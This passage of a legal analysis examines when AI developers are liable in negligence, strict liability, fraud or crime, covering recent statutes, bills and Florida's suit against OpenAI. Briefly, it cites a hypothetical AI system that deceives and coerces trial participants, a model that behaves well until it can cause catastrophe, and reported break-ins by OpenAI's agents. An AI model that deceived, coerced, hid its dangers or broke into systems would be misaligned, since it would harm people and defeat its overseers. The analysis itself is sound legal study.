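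Nobody can measure a difference that small, so the burden of proof may decide the case. The argument is stronger against a prosecutor than against the nonprofits, who have less to prove. Suing five developers at once also partly answers the objection that defeated Hunt. An order from a San Francisco judge would still do little to stop developers in China, and the Trump administration gives competition with China as a reason not to regulate AI heavily. It would also be legally risky for the five companies to agree among themselves to stop. Bot Mutiny cites a CBS News report of another lawsuit, which accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI arm of making an illegal agreement to slow AI development.

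Developers could argue, third, that no law forbids what they are doing. This is relevant but rarely a complete defence. The landfill in *Wilsonville* had state permits, and the court closed it anyway. In *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), the California Supreme Court held that a practice is safe from an "unfairness" claim under the UCL if the legislature has actually permitted it, but not merely because the legislature has failed to forbid it. California's SB 53 places duties on frontier developers, but nothing in those duties clearly permits a company to build a model regardless of the danger. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed in September 2026, gives them even less protection. EconoTimes reports that it calls for companies to commission outside safety checks but sets no mandatory timeline or penalty.

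### Executives' estimates of catastrophe as evidence

The nonprofits rely heavily on what the companies' leaders have said. The complaint quotes Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI "will probably most likely lead to the end of the world". It also cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI's future has a roughly 25% chance of going "really, really badly", and a warning of "civilization destruction" from Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX. Google DeepMind published a paper on AI harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". Anthropic told prospective investors in November 2026 that a catastrophic AI incident might be too big for the whole insurance industry to cover.

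A court can generally admit an executive's statements as evidence against his own company. These statements are much more relevant here than in a suit over a suicide, because they describe the danger the plaintiffs want to prevent. If jurors took Amodei's 25% literally, the argument about tiny probabilities would no longer apply. Anthropic would also struggle to claim that no one in charge had considered the possibility of a catastrophe.

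Conscious disregard also requires a person to be aware of the particular risk that his conduct creates and to go ahead without a good reason. The companies will first reply that the estimates are speculation. Nobody calculated Amodei's figure from data, "really, really badly" could mean many things short of extinction, and the figure covers the whole future of AI, not the release of one model. Altman made his remark months before OpenAI existed, and even Hunt, who used it in his own case, wrote that Altman was "probably joking". This reply is good for offhand remarks but weaker for a considered estimate that an executive repeats for years while making decisions, because people act on uncertain beliefs all the time. A man who fires a gun at someone, thinking there is a 25% chance that it is loaded, is reckless even if he has no data behind that estimate.

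The companies can also point out that they warned the public. That is a good defence to fraud, but a person who discloses a risk can still be reckless in taking it. Their openness matters more as a reason to be cautious about using the warnings as evidence, because if a court treats every public warning as a confession, executives will stop giving warnings and legislators will know less about the danger. Anthropic's statement to investors is especially weak evidence of what its managers believe, because securities law gives a company good reason to list even remote dangers before it sells shares.

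Safety work is the best of the replies, because it is hard to say that a company disregarded a danger if it spent heavily on reducing it, tested its models and held some back. After Florida asked for an injunction, OpenAI said that it had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had further safeguards. Google DeepMind's paper is mostly about how to prevent the harms it describes. But a company that takes some precautions can still be reckless about the danger that remains, just as a driver with failing brakes can be reckless at 20 miles an hour. The jury would have to look at what the company knew after its safety work and which further precautions it turned down.

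The public statements therefore prove that the companies' leaders knew of a general danger, but they prove little about whether any particular decision was unjustified.

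## Where lawmakers set the threshold and where scholars would put it

Legislatures can change how much fault an injured person has to prove. Some recent laws and bills would make AI developers liable for harm without proof that they were careless, while others would protect careless developers from liability. The choice matters most to a developer that was negligent but not reckless. Under current American law, such a developer generally owes compensation but not punitive damages.

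### Liability without proof of carelessness

Under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer is liable for a defective product even if it took every reasonable precaution. Only individuals can claim. They can recover for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and some damage to property and data, but not for purely financial loss.

The claimant still has to prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the injury. The directive makes both easier to prove. A court can order a developer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the developer refuses. If the technology's complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely, and the developer then has to disprove it.

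A developer has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states can remove this defence for some products. The defence might cover behaviour that no known test would have revealed, but it won't protect a developer that skipped a test which would have found the defect.

In September 2025, U.S. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed the *AI LEAD Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), a federal product liability law for AI. It would let individuals, state attorneys general and the U.S. Attorney General sue in federal court. It covers physical harm, financial loss, damage to reputation and emotional distress.

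Under the bill, a claimant could win by proving that the developer was negligent in the design or the warnings, or that the product broke an express promise. She could also win under strict liability by proving that the product was in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous", even if the developer "exercised all possible care". To prove negligent design, she would usually have to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. The bill doesn't make clear whether this requirement also applies to strict liability, so judges would have to decide how strict that liability is.

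Under the AI LEAD Act, a careless developer would face broader liability that is easier to prove. The bill would settle whether AI is a product, and its definition of a design includes "unexpected skills or behaviors". It would void terms of service that waive users' rights, and if the developer were insolvent, the deployer could have to pay instead. In August 2026, PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed the bill as introduced, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. In October 2026, a House Democrat proposed a separate draft to make suing developers easier, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

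### How California's SB 813 lost its safe harbour

A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets a stated condition. The first version of California's SB 813 would have given one to the developer of any AI model certified by a private body that the state attorney general had approved. Certification would have been a defence to every claim for personal injury or property damage except claims of intentional misconduct, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), so even a reckless developer would have escaped liability.

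Fathom, a policy group that hoped to become a certifying body, sponsored the bill. Academics and other AI experts supported it, arguing that AI changes too fast for traditional regulators and that independent experts could keep safety standards up to date. The committee's analysis objected that developers would do only enough to get the certificate. It gave the example of a company that buys certified self-driving software, notices serious faults and puts cars using it on public roads anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could sue neither the company nor the developer. Certifying bodies that competed for customers would also have a reason to lower their standards.

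The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defence with a presumption that a certified developer had taken due care, which a plaintiff could overcome with evidence. Plaintiffs already have to prove carelessness, so the presumption would have made little difference to anyone with a good case.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed a version with neither protection on September 9, 2026. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must set criteria by 2028 for designating independent organizations to assess AI risks, but developers don't have to hire one. In a suit over harm, an audit that followed a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome, so a careless developer remains liable but can offer such an audit as evidence.

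### The Illinois bill to excuse careless mass harm

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), known as SB 3444, would have raised the threshold to recklessness for "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. A frontier model had to have caused or "materially enabled" the harm, either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by acting alone in a way that would be a crime for a human. If the developer had published a safety protocol, followed it before release, and published a report on its assessments of the model, it would have been liable only if it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

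Victims of a merely careless developer that met these conditions would have received nothing. The cut-off also had the perverse effect that a developer could owe less when more people died. Suppose a careless developer's model helps someone make a nerve agent, and damages are $10 million per death. The developer could owe $990 million if 99 people die and nobody else is seriously hurt, but it owes nothing if one more person dies.

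OpenAI backed Illinois bill SB 3444, and Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card", according to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026). *It’s just a bill* (Miller, 2026) quotes testimony in which OpenAI told Illinois senators in May that it did not support the liability shield and had only been silent about it. The Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on May 22, the last action listed on the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

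### Duties to publish and to tell the truth

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act give large developers duties that apply before anyone is hurt, but they do not change the threshold in tort law.

SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The framework must cover catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, of up to $1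 million per violation.

The statute also forbids a developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risk from its frontier models or how it manages that risk. It excuses a statement only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. An executive who honestly but carelessly announces that a model cannot help build a biological weapon could therefore put the company in breach. That threshold is lower than the one for common-law fraud, and the state doesn't have to prove that anyone relied on the statement or lost money.

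New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, imposes similar duties but allows 72 hours to report an incident, and penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. The bill the legislature originally passed would also have banned the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. That ban would have made a negligent release unlawful before it injured anyone, but the final law omits it. Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed in July 2026 (Zimmermann, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*, 2026). It adds compulsory outside audits, but only the state's attorney general can enforce it, according to Legal Examiner.

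An injured person can't sue under these laws for a breach of the safety duties, but she could try to use the breach in a negligence suit through the doctrine of negligence per se, which in California creates a presumption of negligence. If a developer's framework promises to test whether a model helps people make biological weapons, the developer releases the model without running the test, and someone then uses it to make such a weapon, the broken promise would be strong evidence against the developer. A late incident report would be much weaker evidence unless an earlier one would have prevented the injury. The family of a single user who died by suicide would struggle to rely on SB 53 at all, because the legislature aimed it at disasters with many victims.

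Congress could override the state laws. President Trump warned states in December 2025 not to regulate AI, but several kept doing so (Levy, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, 2026). In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a bipartisan draft bill that would suspend some state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The draft covers laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). Under that wording, the bill could suspend SB 53 and the RAISE Act but probably not ordinary negligence law, which applies to everyone.

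*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would override state AI laws, impose a federal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. The AI LEAD Act, by contrast, would leave stronger state protections in place. The Senate draft does not appear to have become law by early December 2026.

| Measure | Who could sue | For what | Result for a careless but not reckless developer |
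|---|---|---|---|
| EU directive | Injured individuals | Death, injury, some damage to property and data | Liable, without proof of carelessness |
| AI LEAD Act (bill) | Individuals and attorneys general | Physical, financial, reputational and emotional harm | Liable, often with less for the claimant to prove |
| SB 813, first version | Injured people | Personal injury and property damage | Not liable if the model was certified |
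| SB 813, as signed | Same as before the law | Same as before the law | Liable as before, but an audit counts as evidence |
| SB 3444 (bill) | Victims of a mass disaster | Mass death, injury or property damage | Not liable if it published and followed its protocol |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | The state | Penalties for breaking the statute | Liable in tort as before, and for penalties if it broke a duty |

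### Weil's case for strict liability

American courts could impose strict liability without a new statute by treating frontier AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting. Under section 20 of the Restatement (Third), such an activity must be uncommon and create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI could conceivably qualify, because only a few firms develop it and the danger might be unusually large. But courts are reluctant to classify more activities as abnormally dangerous, and they typically don't apply the rule to a manufacturer once it has sold the dangerous object.

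Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues for strict liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) because, he says, negligence cases depend on whether the developer failed to take a particular precaution. If nobody knows how to make a very capable model safe, a developer can take every recognized precaution, release the model anyway and owe nothing for the harm it causes. Strict liability would make the developer pay for that harm, giving it a reason to invent better precautions or delay release.

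Strict liability alone does not deal with a catastrophe too large for the company to pay for. Suppose a release has a one-in-100,000 chance of killing a million people, with damages of $10 million for each death. The expected loss is:

0.00001 × 1,000,000 × $10 million = $100 million

A company worth $50 billion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $500,000. It has no financial reason to spend $20 million on a safeguard that would halve the danger, even though the safeguard would cut the total expected loss by $50 million.

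Weil calls such risks uninsurable and would make developers pay for them in advance, through punitive damages in smaller cases. One of his examples is an AI system that runs a clinical trial and uses deception and coercion to recruit participants, who then fall ill. The developer can compensate them, but the incident suggests that the system could have done something far worse.

In the earlier example, suppose the release also has a 10% chance of causing a warning incident like this. Punitive damages of $995 million for the incident would raise the company's expected costs by $99.5 million, which makes up the difference. If the safeguard halves both dangers, it now saves the company an expected $50 million and is worth buying. The company could owe these damages even if it wasn't reckless, because they are based on the danger it created rather than its guilt.

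The proposal depends on estimates that nobody can check. If jurors thought the catastrophe ten times more likely, the award would be almost $10 billion. The proposal also requires a warning incident, so it fails if a model behaves well until it can cause a catastrophe. And a developer might concentrate on preventing small, embarrassing incidents without making a catastrophe less likely. To address this, Weil would set the highest awards where the precautions that would have prevented the incident would also have most reduced the uninsurable risk.

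Courts would also have to depart from current punitive damages law, which requires culpable conduct and limits the size of awards relative to compensation. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an award 526 times the compensation, partly because the potential harm far exceeded the actual harm. But TXO had acted in bad faith, and the Court has since tightened the limits. Legislation would be a safer way to adopt Weil's plan, though it would still have to satisfy the Constitution.

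### The case for keeping negligence

In principle, negligence gives a developer the same reason to take a worthwhile precaution as strict liability does, because a developer that skips the precaution must pay for the resulting harm. Under negligence, however, a careful developer doesn't pay for accidents it could not reasonably have prevented. That matters because developers don't collect all the benefits of their models. If a medical model saves patients who pay very little for it, making the developer pay for every injury could deter it from releasing a model that does more good than harm. Supporters of strict liability can reply that governments could reward developers directly for those benefits, without leaving victims uncompensated.

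Strict liability removes only part of what a plaintiff must prove. She no longer needs an expert to say how much testing was enough, which is the hardest question in a negligence case. She still has to prove causation, and that may be impossible. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that someone whose bank login is stolen may never learn that an AI system helped the thief.

Negligence therefore works well where developers know what precautions to take, such as asking for confirmation before an agent deletes files. Weil's objection is much stronger for dangers that nobody yet knows how to control. A legislature could keep negligence for ordinary products and apply strict liability only to the most capable models, though it would have to decide which models qualify.

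### The case for a higher threshold

People who favour a higher threshold fear that ordinary liability will discourage useful work. Munis reports that OpenAI said it supported SB 3444's approach for reducing serious risks while still letting people and businesses use the technology. AI Frontiers warns that judges without technical expertise could steer AI development in ways they don't intend, and that differing state rules would burden small companies most. Those are good arguments for clear national rules, but they don't justify making victims bear the losses from a developer's carelessness.

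The policy writer Dean Ball proposed a narrower exchange in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Developers that volunteered for certification by government-supervised private bodies would be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse. The public would at least get outside scrutiny in return, and the protection would not cover everything a model might do by itself.

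A recklessness threshold deters poorly because it removes developers' financial reason to take precautions that are worthwhile but not obviously so. It also gives them more reason not to look for dangers, because the doctrine of wilful blindness doesn't cover developers who suspected nothing. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that proving intent in a case involving AI would be very hard, and that liability for highly dangerous activities typically doesn't depend on the defendant's state of mind.

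### Insurance and catastrophes that no company could pay for

Liability insurance can make a company more careful as well as compensate its victims. An insurer that would have to pay for a careless release has a reason to inspect the developer's tests and charge more if the tests are poor. That reason is stronger under strict liability, because the insurer pays for more accidents, and weaker if the law shields developers from liability for carelessness. Weil would require developers to carry insurance in proportion to the harm their systems could do.

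Insurers would find that cover hard to price because they have no record of AI catastrophes to calculate from, and one failure could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. Even a $50 billion policy would pay only 0.5% of the $10 trillion loss in the earlier example.

Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as amended, reactor operators buy insurance and promise to pay into a shared fund after an accident. Together these provide roughly $16 billion, which is the limit of the operators' liability. In exchange for this limit, operators give up important defences after a serious accident, so victims don't have to prove negligence. SB 3444 would have protected AI developers without creating a fund for the people they harmed.

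A fund of that size would still be too small for the worst AI disasters, which is why van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over tort law if they could have only one. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has called for mandatory outside testing and for the power to block models that fail it, in an essay quoted by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Regulators can act before a catastrophe, but they may update their rules too slowly or come under too much industry influence. Van der Merwe and colleagues therefore advise legislatures to be careful about excusing developers from liability just because they followed the rules.

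## One release judged under every standard

Suppose a developer sells cities an AI agent that adjusts the chemicals in their drinking water. As in the earlier negligence example, the agent has a 3% chance of causing a $2 billion harm, and delaying its release for testing and repairs would cost $20 million and cut the chance to 1%. One city installs the agent. It adds far too much of one chemical, and 100 residents die. In the versions below, the danger stays the same while the company's knowledge and statements change. In the last version, there is no accident.

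### Nobody tested for the danger

The families have a strong negligence claim. A reasonable developer would test whether an agent that controls drinking water can poison it, and the delay would have cost $20 million and avoided $40 million in expected loss. The families still have to prove what the missing tests would have found, probably through an expert who examines the agent after the accident.

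They must also prove that the delay would have prevented this accident. It would have removed two of the three percentage points of risk, so on the figures alone the chance is:

(3% − 1%) ÷ 3% ≈ 67%

That is enough in a civil case, but in a criminal case the one-in-three chance that the residents would have died anyway is plainly a reasonable doubt. These percentages matter less if investigators trace the overdose to a particular fault. Causation is almost certain if any competent test would have caught that fault, but even the civil claim would probably fail if no test available at the time would have caught it.

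Recklessness is hard to prove because nobody at the company was aware of the danger. The claim would be stronger if the agent had overdosed a tank during a demonstration, or if an executive had cancelled a test because she feared the result. In California, the failure to do any testing might still be gross negligence, which depends on conduct alone. Prosecutors in some states could charge criminally negligent homicide, but they would have to show a gross deviation from reasonable care. A fraud claim is unavailable because the company never told anyone the agent was safe.

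### Leaders knew of the 3% estimate

Now suppose an internal report put the chance of harm at 3%, and the executives read it and released the agent anyway. The negligence claim becomes easier to prove because the families no longer have to reconstruct what tests would have shown. They can also argue that the company should have warned the city.

It isn't certain that the executives were reckless. The internal report proves they knew of the risk, but a delay would have avoided only $2 of expected loss for every $1 it cost, so refusing to delay doesn't clearly show indifference. If they had also read about a $200,000 valve that would have avoided the same loss by limiting the dose, they would struggle to give an innocent explanation for not using it. A lawyer assessing this version should therefore find out which precautions the executives knew about and what each would have cost.

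The executives could also argue that the risk was justified if they believed the agent would prevent more poisonings than it caused, by catching human operators' mistakes, but not if they only wanted to launch before a competitor. Jurors may also prefer to measure the harm in lives rather than dollars. The delay would have saved two lives on average (2% of 100), and *Grimshaw* shows that jurors may punish a company that seems to have put a price on lives.

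A charge of reckless manslaughter is possible, but the prosecutor would have to prove a gross deviation and show that the overdose came from a fault the delay would have removed. Fraud is still unavailable if the company said nothing. But a city buying a system to run its waterworks will usually ask about safety, so its lawyers should read the sales emails before ruling fraud out.

### Leaders announced that tests had found no serious risk

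If the executives also announced that "our tests found no serious risk", the city has a strong fraud claim. The announcement makes a factual claim about the test results, the executives knew it was false, and the city relied on it when buying the agent. Most jurors would consider a 3% chance of poisoning a city serious. The claim would be much weaker if a marketing employee wrote the sentence without seeing the internal report and the executives never approved it, since some courts refuse to combine what different employees knew to prove fraud.

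The residents never read the announcement, which would defeat an ordinary fraud claim. California makes an exception for lies that put other people in physical danger. In *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District* (1997), school officials had written glowing references for an administrator without mentioning complaints of sexual misconduct. Another school hired him, and he allegedly molested a 13-year-old student there. The California Supreme Court let her sue the officials' districts because the new school had relied on the references, even though she had never seen them. The families could likewise argue that the city relied on the announcement and that their relatives died as a result.

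The lie also strengthens the case for punitive damages. It suggests the executives understood the danger, and it may have persuaded the city to go without its own safeguards. Prosecutors could charge wire fraud, which would not require proof that the announcement caused any deaths.

### Leaders published the estimate

Suppose instead that the company published the 3% figure before the sale. The city can't claim that the company lied about the risk, unless the publication was a half-truth. It might be a half-truth if the company implied that it couldn't reduce the risk further, when it knew that a delay would reduce it to 1%.

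The negligence claim survives, because describing a danger accurately does not make it reasonable to create that danger. The description is also proof that the company knew of the danger. A recklessness claim is about as strong as when the executives kept the estimate to themselves, or a little weaker, because a company that gives a city the chance to protect itself looks less indifferent. This is particularly so if the company also explains how the city can protect itself, for example by keeping a human operator in charge of the pumps.

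By publishing the figure, the company therefore avoids lying but documents that it knew of the risk. The extra evidence harms the company less than it seems to, since a secret internal report would probably come out in discovery. Publication mainly gives the families the figure earlier, so they can quote it in their complaint and use it to defeat a motion to dismiss. If the accident happens, a company that kept quiet has to explain both what it knew and why it didn't disclose it.

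But there is a 97% chance that the accident does not happen, in which case the company may pay nothing for its silence and may have lost sales if it had published. Fear of liability is therefore only a weak reason for a company to publish, which is an argument for statutes that require disclosure, as California's SB 53 does.

Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars plaintiffs from using a repair or warning made after an injury to prove negligence or a defect. No similar general rule covers a warning published before the injury. A legislature could create such a rule, but victims would then lose some of their best evidence of what a company knew.

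### Whether a warning helps people who never agreed to the risk

A person who knowingly accepts a danger may lose the right to sue over it, under a defence called assumption of risk. The defence would not work against someone who turned on a tap without having heard of the agent. It would probably fail even if the company had written to every household, because people can't easily stop using their only water supply.

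In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), a driver lost control of her Rambler, allegedly because of a defect, and hit another vehicle. The California Supreme Court allowed the people in the other vehicle to sue under strict product liability. It reasoned that bystanders deserve at least as much protection as buyers, who can inspect a product or choose a different manufacturer. Like those bystanders, the city's residents had no chance to do either.

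A warning can still protect bystanders indirectly, if someone who receives it takes precautions. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), an asbestos case, the California Supreme Court held that a supplier can meet its duty to warn by warning a buyer it reasonably relies on to pass the warning along. The developer could use that case against a claim that it failed to warn the residents. The case would not help against a claim that the agent was badly designed, and courts generally expect a manufacturer to remove a danger when it reasonably can, even if it has warned people.

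The city's response may also affect who pays. If the developer told the city to keep an operator on duty and the city sent the operator home, a jury could assign it part of the fault, though the residents would still bear none.

### Leaders knew of the estimate, but no accident followed

If the executives release the agent despite the secret 3% estimate and it causes no harm, the residents have no negligence or recklessness claim. A prosecutor could consider a reckless endangerment charge in a state with a suitable offence, but would have to persuade jurors that 3% was a substantial risk even though no accident had happened. If the agent is still running, the city or the state could ask a judge to order the company to repair it.

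The executives behaved as badly as they did when 100 people died. In theory, the fear of paying for the accident deters them, but only if the company could afford to pay. The delay lowers the chance of having to pay by two percentage points, so it is worth $20 million only if the company has at least $1 billion to lose.

If the company had also announced that its tests found no serious risk, prosecutors could still charge wire fraud, and the city might recover the difference between what it paid and what the agent was worth.

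| | Nobody tested | Secret 3% estimate | Estimate known but denied | Estimate published | Secret estimate, no accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents' negligence claim | Strong | Very strong | Very strong | Very strong | Unavailable |
| Punitive damages for recklessness | Weak | Arguable | Strong | Arguable | Unavailable |
| Manslaughter or negligent homicide | Weak | Possible | Possible | Possible | Unavailable |
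| Reckless endangerment, where it exists | Weak | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible but hard to prove |
| City's fraud claim | Unavailable | Unavailable | Strong | Unavailable if the figure was fairly presented | Unavailable |
| Wire fraud | Unavailable | Unavailable | Strong | Unavailable if the figure was fairly presented | Unavailable |
| Missing fact that could change the answer | Whether anyone suspected the fault | Whether leaders knew of a much cheaper precaution | Whether the person who made the announcement knew the estimate | Whether the city could act on the warning | Whether the agent is still running |

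### Florida's ten counts against OpenAI and Sam Altman

A real plaintiff seldom knows at the start which version is true, so it pleads several claims and waits for discovery. Florida did this in the civil *Complaint* it filed on June 1, 2026, separately from its criminal investigation. The state repeats the same 171 paragraphs of allegations in each of ten counts. Nine of the counts are against both OpenAI and Altman, and the fraud count is against OpenAI alone.

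| Count | What Florida pleads about the defendants' state of mind | Is "should have known" enough? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unfair practices | They knew or should have known the practices were unfair | Yes |
| 2. Unconscionable practices | They knew or should have known the practices were unconscionable | Yes |
| 3. Deceptive practices | They knew, or should have known, that their claims would mislead | Yes |
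| 4. Collecting children's data | They actually knew that children under 13 used ChatGPT | Probably not |
| 5. Negligence | The harm was foreseeable | Yes |
| 6. Gross negligence | They were aware or should have been aware, and consciously disregarded the danger | Not by itself |
| 7. Defective design | They knew or should have known of the harms | More than the claim needs |
| 8. Failure to warn | They knew or should have known of the harms | Yes |
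| 9. Fraudulent misrepresentation | OpenAI "has known, or should have known" that ChatGPT was unsafe for teenagers | Doubtful |
| 10. Public nuisance | They knew or should have known that ChatGPT would create a nuisance | Probably |

The first four counts are brought under Florida's consumer-protection statute. A company can violate that statute regardless of what it knew, but it faces a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation only if the violation was willful. Under the statute, a violation is willful if the defendant "knew or should have known" that the conduct was unfair or deceptive. In *Safeco*, the U.S. Supreme Court read "willful" in a federal statute more narrowly, to require at least recklessness. A court could therefore find that OpenAI willfully violated Florida's statute even if the company was only careless about whether its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

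The penalties could still be large. Florida alleges that tens of thousands of children under 13 in the state use ChatGPT. If a court counted each child as one violation, the maximum for 20,000 children would be $200 million. But the statute excludes claims for personal injury or death, so the state will probably have to use the deaths it describes as evidence of danger rather than seek compensation for them under these counts.

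The count about children's data is harder to prove. Florida bases it on a federal privacy law that applies to online services that are directed to children or whose operators have "actual knowledge" that they are collecting a child's personal information. The state argues that OpenAI must know because news outlets have reported that young children use chatbots. OpenAI can reply that knowing some children use ChatGPT is different from knowing that a particular user is a child. The looser definition of "willful" does not help Florida prove knowledge, because it affects the penalty, not whether OpenAI violated the law.

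The unconscionability count also looks weak. Florida cites a test for one-sided contract terms but complains mostly about missing safety features and misleading claims, and it does not identify a particular unfair term.

### Negligence and product liability in Florida's suit

"Should have known" is the ordinary standard for negligence. Florida argues that OpenAI took on its duty of care voluntarily, as a condition of selling ChatGPT in the state. Florida would have a firmer basis in the rule Judge Conway applied in *Garcia*, that a company owes a duty of care when it creates a foreseeable risk. The larger difficulty is whose losses the state can recover. The families of the people who died can bring their own suits. If Florida sues over its own spending on police or health care, OpenAI can argue that negligence law seldom covers purely financial losses.

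A design can be defective even if nobody could have known of the danger, so Florida pleads more knowledge than its design-defect count requires. The failure-to-warn count does depend on knowledge, although Florida labels it strict liability. A Florida appeals court held in *Ferayorni v. Hyundai* (1998) that a manufacturer must warn only of risks that were known or knowable when it sold the product.

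A warning would also have done little for some of the victims. Florida says OpenAI failed to warn users that ChatGPT might suggest violence. A parent might have acted on such a warning, but it is hard to see how warning the man accused of shooting students at Florida State University would have protected them.

OpenAI could answer both product counts by arguing that ChatGPT is not a product, as it does in the separate suits over the shooting, according to Law360.

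### Where "should have known" may fall short

In the gross negligence count, Florida alleges that the defendants were aware, or should have been aware, of a great danger and went ahead in conscious disregard of it. Florida courts may attribute awareness to a defendant who should have noticed a danger, but a defendant can't consciously disregard a danger he didn't notice. Florida therefore needs evidence of what Altman and other leaders knew.

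Florida's best evidence concerns GPT-4o, the model OpenAI released in May 2024. The state alleges that OpenAI moved the launch to the day before a Google release, cut months of testing to one week, and planned the launch party, in an employee's words, "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". Altman allegedly overruled safety staff who wanted more time. If true, this is good evidence of negligence, but it is closer to the version of the water example in which nobody tested than to the version in which leaders read the 3% estimate. Staff who ask for time to look for dangers may not yet have found any. Florida's case would be much stronger if staff had told Altman that the model encouraged suicidal users.

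Florida also has to connect GPT-4o to injuries in the state. It names five people who used the model, but at least four of them lived elsewhere, and it does not say that the accused Florida State gunman used GPT-4o.

Florida only reserves the right to seek punitive damages in the gross negligence count, but it asks for them in its closing list of remedies. Plaintiffs in the state ordinarily have to show a judge some evidence before they can claim punitive damages.

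The fraud count has the most doubtful wording. Florida quotes OpenAI's statement that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" and alleges that the company knew, or should have known, that ChatGPT was not safe for teenagers. In *Butler v. Yusem* (2010), the Florida Supreme Court listed knowledge that a statement is false as an element of fraud. Some older Florida decisions also allow fraud claims against a speaker who should have known, so a judge might not dismiss the claim over those words alone. But if carelessness were enough, fraud would differ little from negligent misrepresentation, which Florida has not pleaded. The state would be safer proving that someone who approved the statement had read test results that contradicted it.

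Fraud also requires someone who relied on the statement, but the fraud count refers to "consumers in Florida" without naming a parent who read it. The deceptive practices count is stronger because it uses much the same facts and requires neither knowledge nor an identified victim.

Public nuisance requires less knowledge than fraud, but courts may object to how much Florida is asking for. In *Penelas v. Arms Technology* (2001), a Florida appeals court rejected Miami-Dade County's nuisance suit against gun manufacturers as an attempt to regulate guns through the courts. Florida can reply that manufacturers lose control of their guns once they sell them, whereas OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own systems and can change it at any time.

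### OpenAI's own warnings as evidence

To show that OpenAI knew of the danger, Florida quotes the company's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. In it, OpenAI disclosed that the model might give advice on committing crimes in response to unsafe prompts, which is the kind of harm at issue. But in the same passage OpenAI described extra training meant to reduce the problem, so the report is better evidence that the company knew of the danger than that it ignored it.

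Altman's remarks about AI ending the world, which Florida also cites, are much weaker evidence because they don't concern any particular fault in ChatGPT.

Florida used OpenAI's statements in the same way in its September motion for an injunction. The attorney general, James Uthmeier, says the company has admitted it can't regulate its own technology (Perry, 2026, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*). The state's lawyers wrote that the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast" (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). But supporting a new law is not an admission of breaking an existing one. The motion also cites break-ins by OpenAI's agents, which are better evidence because they are actual incidents.

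### OpenAI's response and the state of the case

OpenAI did not immediately comment when Florida sued, according to PBS's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*. Its reported response has mainly been about which court should hear the case. OpenAI moved the suit from Highlands County to a federal court in Fort Pierce, arguing that the suit's references to the children's privacy law raised federal questions, and in July Florida asked for the case to be sent back (Breckenridge, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*). Florida had said in its complaint that it was making no federal claims.

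The judge sent the suit back to state court in September. She ruled that she had no jurisdiction over state consumer claims based on a breach of federal law, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). She did not decide whether the allegations are true. Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists the September motion as the latest event, and no ruling on that motion had become public by early December 2026.

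### Common mistakes in judging a release

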